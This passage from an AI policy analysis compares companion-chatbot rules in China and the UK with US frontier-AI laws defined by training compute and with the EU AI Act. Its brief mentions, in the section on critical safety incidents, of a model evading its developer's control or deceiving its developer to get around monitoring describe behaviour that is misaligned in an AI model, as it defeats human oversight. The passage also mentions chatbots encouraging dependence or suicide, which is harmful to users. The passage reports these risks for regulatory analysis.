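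For a large company, the power to remove its app matters far more than the fines. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the ordinary fine at roughly $1,500 to $15,000, imposed only if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Fines can reach about $30,000 when a violation involving life or health has caused harm. Under California's SB 1119, by contrast, penalties grow with the number of children affected.

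### Does China's definition cover a confidant?

The sixteen-year-old who used a general assistant for chemistry and confided in it about a divorce is a hard case in China too. When the assistant later asks how the student is coping, this looks like emotional support, which article 2 mentions. But the article applies to the *provision* of sustained emotional interaction services, so the operator can argue that it provides a homework tool and that the student chose to confide in it.

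Whether the measures cover a general assistant depends largely on what "sustained" means, which they do not define. It could refer to one long conversation, a series of conversations over several weeks, or a service whose maker intends users to come back for emotional reasons. The third meaning would usually exclude a general assistant. The second would cover this one if the student kept returning to the subject, and the operator might not know in advance which users would do so.

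In a law journal article on "precise regulation" of these services, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures' concepts need better definition. They recommend combining a general description with a list of examples, and setting separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would presumably help divide responsibility between the operator of a companion app and the developer of the model behind it.

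If the measures did cover the assistant, it could still help the student with both chemistry and the divorce. The measures ban virtual intimate relationships for minors, but a sympathetic homework tool does not act as a partner or relative. The operator would have to switch the student to a minor mode, with settings such as time limits and reminders of the real world, and could not let the assistant encourage dependence. If the student were thirteen, the operator would also need a guardian's consent.

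### What the companies removed

China's largest AI companies withdrew companion features before any court or regulator had decided the question. Tencent removed the companion service from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba closed the companion features in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. All three companies removed the characters that users had customised but kept the general assistant. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security.

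The measures allow virtual partners for adults, so the companies went further than required. A likely reason is that a small companion feature could have subjected an assistant that most people use for other things to assessments and the threat of removal from app stores. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a separate app for chatting with characters, and planned to delete their data from Doubao on 15 October.

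Moving companions into their own app has some merit, because regulators can easily identify Maoxiang as a service that offers emotional interaction. Its protections for children seemed weak at first, though. Just Security found that its privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification, and that a user could trigger the minor mode by saying they were underage. In that mode, four characters remained, all tutors or homework helpers.

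The separation does less for people who confide in the assistant itself. A user can often recreate a companion by describing one in the chat. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, through Reddit discussions, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. It found that people write behavioural instructions to create a companion, and sometimes move it to another platform to preserve it. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reported that some users likewise tried to upload their chat histories to other apps after the Chinese closures.

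Losing a companion can itself be painful. Li Linlin, 24, told Fu about crying for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged some 700,000 words over two years. The people Lee and colleagues studied found platform changes, such as new guardrails or the retirement of a model, more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. The Chinese measures require providers to give notice before ending a service but set no minimum period, and users of the largest platforms got about ten days' notice.

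People who depend on a chatbot are the most likely to suffer when it shuts down. A law against emotional dependence could therefore require companies to close chatbots gradually and help users who need it. The measures instead let each company decide how to close its chatbot.

The early reports describe companies acting ahead of enforcement and mention no fines under the measures. Sixth Tone reports that officials summoned Zhumengdao, a chat app, in June 2025 over vulgar content that harmed minors, but this was before the draft existed. It also reports that several other chatbots gained users from Doubao and Qwen after the closures and began to require identity checks. If people move to small apps that comply late, as Just Security warns they might, the regulator will have to look for harm in apps it knows less about.

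### The UK plan: restricting a feature wherever it appears

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), published on 15 June, is mainly about that ban, but the plan also covers chatbots. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) quotes the plan's two parts on chatbots. One bars under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots, meaning those designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play. The other would restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s "on AI chatbots more widely".

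The first part regulates a class of product in the usual way. If a regulator decides that an app is a romantic companion, the app must keep minors out. The second part regulates a feature, and applies only to an intimate function within a general assistant, a game or a search engine.

This avoids a defect of California's SB 1119, whose time limits apply to a 17-year-old's coding sessions as well as to personal conversations. A rule on features could stop the assistant from acting as the student's girlfriend without restricting the coding help. The operator also gains nothing by calling the product a work tool, because the rule doesn't depend on the type of product. New York's law similarly prohibits a list of features for minors, and it covers almost any chatbot.

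The feature then has to be defined instead, and McStay wrote in July that nobody had yet defined "intimate functionality". The table compares two possible readings of the UK plan with the Chinese measures, assuming that those measures cover the chatbot.

| What the chatbot does with a 16-year-old | China | UK, if "intimate" means sexual | UK, if "intimate" includes emotional closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
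| Takes part in sexual role-play | Prohibited | Restricted | Restricted |
| Plays a devoted boyfriend, with no sexual content | Prohibited | Probably allowed in a general assistant | Restricted |
| Speaks as the user's dead grandmother | Prohibited | Allowed | Probably restricted |
| Remembers a family problem and asks about it | Allowed, with duties | Allowed | Possibly restricted |
| Explains molar mass | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

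McStay cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's criticism that the plan targets content rather than design. If the rule covers only features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", it may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although people build companions with them. OpenAI abandoned a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT in March 2026, so it could say it had designed no such feature. Read this narrowly, the rule would change little for ChatGPT, the assistant that most British teenagers use.

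The broad reading has the opposite problem, because if emotional support is an intimate functionality, an assistant might have to withhold comfort from a teenager who says that someone close to them has died. The government's own product-safety guidance for education offers a possible middle course. As McStay reports, it warns against systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood" or try to "cultivate personal relationships with users". An assistant can tell a grieving student that their reaction is normal and suggest whom to talk to without claiming to love them.

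Restricting a feature is also technically harder than it sounds. An operator can delete a menu of virtual girlfriends, as the Chinese companies did, but it can't delete a language model's ability to speak affectionately, because that ability comes from the same training as everything else the model writes. It can only train or instruct the model to avoid affectionate language and test how often it fails. A workable UK rule would have to set an acceptable failure rate, or at least specify what testing an operator must do.

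A feature rule may also miss crises that don't involve the feature. A teenager can tell an assistant that has no intimate functions about suicidal thoughts. Restricting those functions would not require its operator to have a protocol for that conversation. The UK would still need a separate duty that applies to the whole chatbot.

The plan was still developing in the autumn. On 8 September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, made a Commons statement on the government's "next steps", recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). Ten days later the government revised its fact sheet, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New rules to protect children online* (2026). On 24 November the communications regulator, Ofcom, published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions. There still appears to have been no settled official definition of "intimate functionality"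 by then. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, so its view of what counts as intimate could matter a great deal, but the discussion paper is not binding.

### What British teenagers report

McStay, a professor at Bangor University, thinks the government is preparing to regulate the wrong danger. His main evidence is a 2025 survey that he and a colleague, Vian Bakir, conducted with funding from Responsible AI UK. They screened 1,279 UK teenagers, of whom 1,009 (79%) had used an AI companion. They then questioned those users, a demographically representative group aged 13 to 18.

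Of the users, 78% said they used ChatGPT. Their most common reason was getting advice, followed by entertainment and curiosity. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once, and two-thirds said AI had no effect on their friendships. McStay describes 7% as withdrawing into these relationships.

The 79% figure depends on a broad idea of what a companion is. It is very close to the figure in Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), which counts all chatbot use. The two surveys differ in date and probably in the ages they cover, but the similarity suggests that McStay and Bakir's "companion users" are not very different from chatbot users in general. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend could reasonably count as a companion user, though few parents would call that having an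 AI companion.

A broad definition also makes romance look rarer. About fifty of the 1,009 teenagers gave romance or sex as a reason. If only 250 of the teenagers had used a dedicated companion app, including all fifty, a survey limited to those users would have reported 20% instead of 5%. Some teenagers may also have been too embarrassed to admit to using a romantic chatbot, which would lower the number further.

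McStay concludes that rules limited to dedicated companion apps would miss most of the teenagers who use AI in this way. The survey supports this well, and confiding something serious in an AI is a better sign of companionship than opening ChatGPT. The survey is weaker evidence about where the harm is. A ban on romantic bots will do little for the 7% who are withdrawing if they mainly seek advice from general assistants, but it is a sensible place for the government to start if they are mostly the teenagers with virtual partners. Even 5% of the country's teenage users is a very large number of children.

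### Roles and signs of addiction on Reddit

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found evidence of differences between chatbot roles in a much larger body of text. For *Frictionless Love*, they collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 interactions between a person and a chatbot. They grouped the chatbots into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, coach, guardian and philosopher. They identified the benefits and harms that users described and compared the harms with a standard list of six signs of behavioural addiction.

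Chatbots acting as romantic partners were often associated with users regulating their moods through the chatbot (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption of daily life, including damage to offline relationships and personal goals, was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). The result for coaches is surprising because a coach sounds like the healthier choice, and users credited coaches with practical benefits such as personal growth. This may be because people act on a coach's advice, so a bad coach can affect their jobs and friendships more directly than a flattering romantic partner can.

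Agarwal and colleagues argue that a companion's role should be central to its design. This suggests that lawmakers should set different safeguards for different roles. A ban on romance alone would not cover a chatbot that acts as a coach. A romantic chatbot might need limits on attachment and a considerate way of ending the relationship, while a coach might need to encourage users to check important decisions with someone they know.

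The posts can't show how common any of these problems are, because people choose whether to write on Reddit, and someone whose chatbot coach helped them to run three times a week has little reason to post about it. The sample is also skewed. About 62% of the posts came from a community for Replika, a companion app, and another 28% from one for Character.AI, where the researchers kept only posts above a popularity threshold. The findings therefore apply mainly to dedicated companion apps, while the teenagers McStay and Bakir studied mostly used ChatGPT.

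The researchers also inferred signs of addiction from what users wrote rather than diagnosing anyone, so a joke about being hopelessly addicted could be mistaken for a real problem. Cause and effect are uncertain too, since people whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to look for a coach.

Self-selected posts are still useful for finding harms that nobody thought to ask about. They are good evidence that some people blame a coach-like chatbot for disrupting their lives, and they give regulators a reason to include such chatbots in a proper survey or trial. But they are too weak to justify a rule treating chatbots that act as coaches as more dangerous than those that act as romantic partners.

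Rules that depend on an AI's role would also be hard to apply to general assistants. One conversation can begin with a training plan and end with a declaration of love, without the user switching apps or choosing a character. The operator would have to detect changes in the role from the conversation itself. That is possible in principle, but it requires constantly analysing intimate chats, which many users would consider harmful in itself.

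### IEEE 7014.1: defining emulated empathy

McStay proposes defining the feature without relying on roles or product categories. In June 2026 the engineering association IEEE published standard 7014.1-2026, a recommended practice on the ethics of "emulated empathy" in general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user. McStay chaired the working group, which spent about two years writing the standard, and has since promoted it to parliamentary groups and European regulators. He therefore has an interest in praising it, though he states his role openly.

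The standard distinguishes two kinds of empathy. In *weak empathy*, a system senses and responds to a person's emotional state without feeling anything. *Strong empathy*, the human kind, adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. *Emulated empathy* is technology designed to appear to have strong empathy while having only the weak kind. McStay proposes defining an intimate functionality as this gap between apparent and actual empathy.

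Suppose a teenager tells an assistant they failed an exam. "Many people retake it, and here is how" responds to the problem. "You sound disappointed" recognises an emotion, which is possible with weak empathy. "I'm heartbroken for you, and I'll always be here" presents the software as a being that has feelings and has made a commitment. The third reply clearly meets the definition, even though it contains nothing romantic and the assistant has no companion mode.

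The concept fills a gap in the research. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that debates about emotional AI have focused on software that recognises emotions and paid too little attention to software that performs care. They also see a difficulty for the standard, because a chatbot's human-like manner often arises from language itself, without deliberate design, and its developer may not fully control it. The word "engineered" could therefore cause the same disputes as "designed" does in New York's 2025 law.

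Another difficulty is that the definition is broad. McStay writes that emulated empathy is present in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm. A ban for minors on that basis would cover almost every chatbot and might require all of them to be cold. Emulated empathy is a better reason for graduated duties than for a ban, and most of the standard's 29 recommendations seem intended as such duties. They include explaining weak empathy when a user signs up, repeating the explanation in long sessions, watching for early signs of dependency, and guiding distressed users towards human help.

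Disclosure is probably the least effective of these. In McStay and Bakir's survey, 77% of teenage users knew that AI cannot feel, yet more than half of all users had confided something serious. Disclosure could help the rest, but knowing that a chatbot has no feelings evidently doesn't stop people from wanting to talk to it. Teo and colleagues add that some vulnerabilities emerge only through repeated interaction, so an operator can't identify every vulnerable user at sign-up. The recommendation to look for dependency as it develops addresses this problem more directly, but reduces users' privacy somewhat.

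The standard has no legal force unless regulators adopt it, for example in a code of practice. Ofcom could use the standard's recommendations as a list of behaviours for operators to test, much as Colorado's draft rules do. Parliament could reserve outright restrictions for functions that are easier to recognise, such as acting as a fourteen-year-old's virtual boyfriend or claiming to be a child's dead parent. A warm tone is much harder to regulate, because the same sentence can comfort one teenager and encourage another to stop talking to their friends.

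## Frontier AI laws: coverage by training compute

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier laws to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how the models are later used. The laws use training compute because it is much easier to measure than a quality like a chatbot's warmth, and because general ability tends to rise with it among models of the same type and period. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, since they have to reserve the chips.

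### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is six operations per parameter per token.

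Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The larger Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

| Model | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% of the threshold | 6% of the threshold |
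| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times the threshold | 38% of the threshold |

The larger model is above 10^25, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, but well below the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

An inspector can check such an estimate against the hardware. Meta used up to 16,000 chips for the larger model, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the chips would need about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about six months to reach 10^26. A run of that size produces electricity bills and cloud contracts, so it is hard to hide from someone with access to the company's records.

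Outsiders have a harder time estimating training compute because the leading companies rarely publish their models' sizes or training data. Some models also use only some of their parameters for each token. V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if N is 37 billion. Using 671 billion instead would give an answer about 18 times too high.

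### The federal order, SB 1047 and the veto

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American benchmark at 10^26 operations of training compute. Developers of models above that level had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

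The lower threshold was a sensible way to reach small, specialised models. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is over the biological threshold but far below the general one. The state laws have no biological threshold, and they would probably not cover a model like Evo 2 at any size, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

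California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but attached much heavier duties. It covered models that exceeded the threshold and cost over $100 million to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*, described the bill's purpose as preventing AI-induced "catastrophes". Developers would have had to test their models, be able to shut them down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

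Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them.

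Wiener replied that the veto left the companies building the most powerful models without binding restrictions, and that nobody can enforce voluntary commitments. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

How a model is deployed matters little for the harms in the bill, since a model that can help with a biological weapon can do so in any role. Newsom's point about small models is harder to answer. Supporters could say that a law should start with the most likely source of danger, but they would be conceding that it will miss others.

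Wang and colleagues object to testing models separately from how they are used, and they extend this objection to SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. The objection is weaker for weapons than for emotional dependence, because a tester can ask the model for a dangerous protocol and have an expert judge whether the protocol would work.

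A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of how a model is deployed, so his objection to the definition can't have been decisive. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. The important difference is in the duties. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish, report and keep their own promises, and doesn't require them to withhold a dangerous model. Newsom followed the same pattern two weeks later with SB 243 and AB 1064.

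A working group that Newsom convened after the veto helped bring about this change. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the group's report strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its recommendations in July 2025.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's definitions. New York's legislature had passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Hochul thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

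All three laws use SB 53's compute and revenue tests. The compute total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company that has trained a model above the threshold is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer has to do three more things:

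- publish a safety framework and follow it, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its plans for dealing with them
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report on each model
- send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

The revenue test can exempt a well-funded company with low sales. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer, but it needs no safety framework if its sales are below $500 million. Such a company may be under more pressure to release quickly than an established one.

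| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Registration | None | Statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Annual statement and a fee |
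| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Main regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as did the version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed. Only the state can seek these penalties. Even $3 million is small for companies with billions in revenue, so bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably deter them more.

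Illinois has the strictest verification requirements. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. The audit covers compliance with the law, not whether the model is safe. An auditor can therefore truthfully report that a company kept its commitments even if the company committed to little in its framework.

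New York and Illinois also keep SB 53's measure of a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident). Under all three laws, the harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that is already publicly available in a similar form doesn't count.

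These laws define critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly leaving out near misses, which aviation regulators learn a lot from. Theft of model parameters and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. If police arrest someone who is halfway to making a biological weapon with a model's help, the developer may have nothing to report, because no harm has occurred. The one clear exception to the harm requirement is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

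Defenders of the laws see modest duties as an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as building the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. This is reasonable if regulators get that evidence before a catastrophe happens.

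California may already be moving beyond its current law. In November 2026, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Congress could also override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but to give the federal government power to block unsafe models, which would go well beyond anything in the three state laws.

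### Where compute and capability come apart

A compute threshold works best if developers can't get the same abilities with less training compute. Developers have at least four ways to do this or to keep some of their compute from being counted.

**Distillation** means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported fine-tuning several existing models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model, R1. One of the fine-tuned models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without examples from R1, the resulting model solved 47%.

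If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. Training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24, so the total is still under 4% of the threshold. SB 53 counts the original training and later modifications, but doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher or generate its answers. A contest score is only weak evidence that a student would match its teacher at planning a biological attack, though it does show how little compute it can take to pass on an ability.

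New York's original act tried to deal with this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended act drops that clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost over $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains the changes as conforming to California's law. Dropping the distillation clause may matter less than it seems. At ordinary rental prices, the training pass through DeepSeek's examples would cost a few thousand dollars, so the clause would probably not have covered that student model.

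**More computation at the time of use** can improve a model's answers without further training. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its new o1 model solved 74% of the problems from the same contest with one attempt at each. With the same training compute, the score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it used a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts.

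Generating a token takes a model with N parameters roughly 2N operations, since there is no backward calculation. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each by a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of what Meta used to train its model of that size. A determined user can afford this for one important question, but it is too expensive to do for every question. This weakness therefore matters less for general use than for the few dangerous tasks that frontier laws address.

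**More efficient training** lowers the compute needed for a given ability every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4.4 × 10^24. DeepSeek's V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, is consistent with this trend. It used less than a tenth of the compute but did better on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

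How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. The leading companies have generally used efficiency gains to build better models rather than to train with less compute, so a high threshold can still cover frontier models. But it can miss dangerous models behind the frontier, since a model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better one is released. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

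**Splitting development** between companies could produce a frontier model with no frontier developer under SB 53's wording. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to an unrelated company, which adds 3 × 10^25 operations of further training. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 arguably makes it a frontier model. But AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trained such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. Read literally, this definition covers neither company, because neither used that much compute itself.

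New York uses the same phrase, but it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover companies that agree to divide the work. Illinois has the same definition and omits the phrase. Neither state clearly covers a buyer who had no arrangement with the seller before the first training run. A court might interpret California's law according to its purpose and hold the second company responsible, but a company facing penalties could legitimately rely on the literal wording.

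These weaknesses make compute a worse measure of danger, but it still has some use, because a model trained with 10^26 operations by a competent company is very likely to be capable. The more serious problem is that the threshold leaves out models it should cover.

### Three proposed repairs

**Measuring capability** would solve most of these problems in principle. A law could cover any model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen, however its developer trained it. SB 53 already relies on measured capability once the compute test is met, since it requires large developers to set and assess their own capability thresholds. But if the measurement also decided which developers the law covers, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers would have a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities.

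A test's result also depends on how the tester prompts and adapts the model. Wang and colleagues point out that these choices can make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task. A developer that wanted to avoid being covered by the law could test its model with weak prompts and accurately report a low score.

A legislature could use training compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. If the testing threshold were 10^25 operations, Meta would have had to test Llama 3.1 405B, but would have had no further obligations if the model did badly on dangerous tasks. Developers could no longer avoid those obligations by not testing. They could still run poor tests, so independent testers would be needed. A distilled model might also fall below even the lower threshold.

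SB 53 already provides for **periodic revision**. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour compute over measured capability, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained.

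The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. It must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold as the leading models grow. That would keep the law's coverage narrow, but a model as dangerous as those of 2026 could drop out of the law because others had overtaken it. Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered but would also include more small companies each year.

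California's decision will also affect other states. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so the common model will end if California alone changes the number.

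In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed **covering companies instead of models**. The test could be, for example, whether a company spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which doesn't depend on any single training run. SB 53 also tests company revenue, but only to narrow the group of companies with heavy duties, and those duties still concern only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer's safety framework can therefore leave out a small model distilled from its own best one.

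Under a company test, the framework could cover that small model, the software that gives a model more computing time to produce an answer, and experiments that the company never releases. A more efficient training method wouldn't exempt the company unless its total spending also fell. The company would also find it hard to evade the test by dividing work among subsidiaries, provided the law counted their spending together.

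Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would not cover an outsider who distils a regulated company's model, or a small firm that buys a model and trains it further. It could also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software and has no general-purpose model, unless the law added a second test. It is probably the best of the three approaches for risks that arise inside large companies, such as theft of model parameters or loss of control during internal use. But a law still needs some test of the model itself to address dangerous abilities that spread to small developers.

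### A companion app on a small model

None of these changes would much help someone who becomes dependent on a companion app. Suppose the app runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the model took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the American threshold. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of affectionate conversation adds about 4.8 × 10^18 operations, a negligible amount. The features that matter to the user, such as persona and memory, need almost no training compute.

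Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would bring the model under SB 53, but the law would still do little to regulate a user's relationship with the app. Emotional dependence isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If a user died by suicide after the app encouraged it, the death wouldn't involve a weapon, an autonomous crime by the model or an escape from control. Even 60 such deaths over a year would probably not count as a single incident.

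The same is true if the companion runs on a frontier model. SB 53 would bind the model's developer, but the safety framework it requires would concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law might help most indirectly, by making the developer publish the model's intended uses and general restrictions, which a regulator applying a role-based law could use as evidence. If the developer forbids companion apps for children and an operator builds one anyway, the operator will find it harder to argue that nobody foresaw the problem.

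Critics can see this as proof that Newsom was right in 2024 to object to a law that ignores use. Defenders of frontier laws reply that nobody should judge a law by harms it wasn't written to prevent. California wrote SB 53 to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so in the defenders' view, a companion app that escapes it shows that the exemption is working. The state passed SB 243 for companion chatbots in the same session, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes frontier models and companion chatbots as separate subjects of state legislation within one trend.

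That reply is convincing for companion apps, but not for every small model. A distilled model that could help with a biological weapon would pose the harm that SB 53 is meant to prevent, yet the law wouldn't cover it because, like the companion, it falls below the compute threshold. A fair test of the threshold would count how many such dangerous models fall below it. Nobody knows the number, partly because the laws don't require anyone below the threshold to check.

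There is also a good argument for regulating developers even if the harm comes from how people use a model. Courts are reluctant to hold the maker of a general tool responsible for distant and unpredictable uses. Telephone makers, in Wang and colleagues' example, aren't liable for crimes planned over the phone. If a law applies only after a harmful use, there may be only an anonymous user to punish, and no penalty would be adequate after a mass-casualty attack. Even Wang and colleagues, who allow technical rules only as a last resort, compare such cases with nuclear safety. Companion apps are different because the operator is known, chooses the persona and can change the product after the first complaint.

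A single statute could combine both approaches. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill that would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans on public safety and child protection. It could have covered a company like OpenAI as both. The law Illinois enacted covers only frontier developers, so a large chatbot provider that trains no frontier model has no duties under it.

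## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and compute in one law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI by both role and capability. It classifies AI systems mainly by intended purpose. It also puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the heaviest of those duties depend on training compute. Late in the process, negotiators added the model rules because a model that could serve nearly every purpose did not fit a list of purposes.

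### From one test to two

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 used only the purpose test. It defined intended purpose as the use a provider intends for a system, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, which for a chatbot is usually the operator. A system was high-risk if its purpose was on a list in Annex III, which included recruitment and credit scoring, or if it was part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed outside assessment.

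Regulating by intended purpose suited most of the AI that regulators had in mind in 2021. Wang and Barocas explain that developers build a predictive system for one task and that such systems are all tools for making decisions, so a regulator can ask about fairness and accuracy in all of them. The developer of a language model could have no particular use in mind, and the 2021 proposal had no category for such a model.

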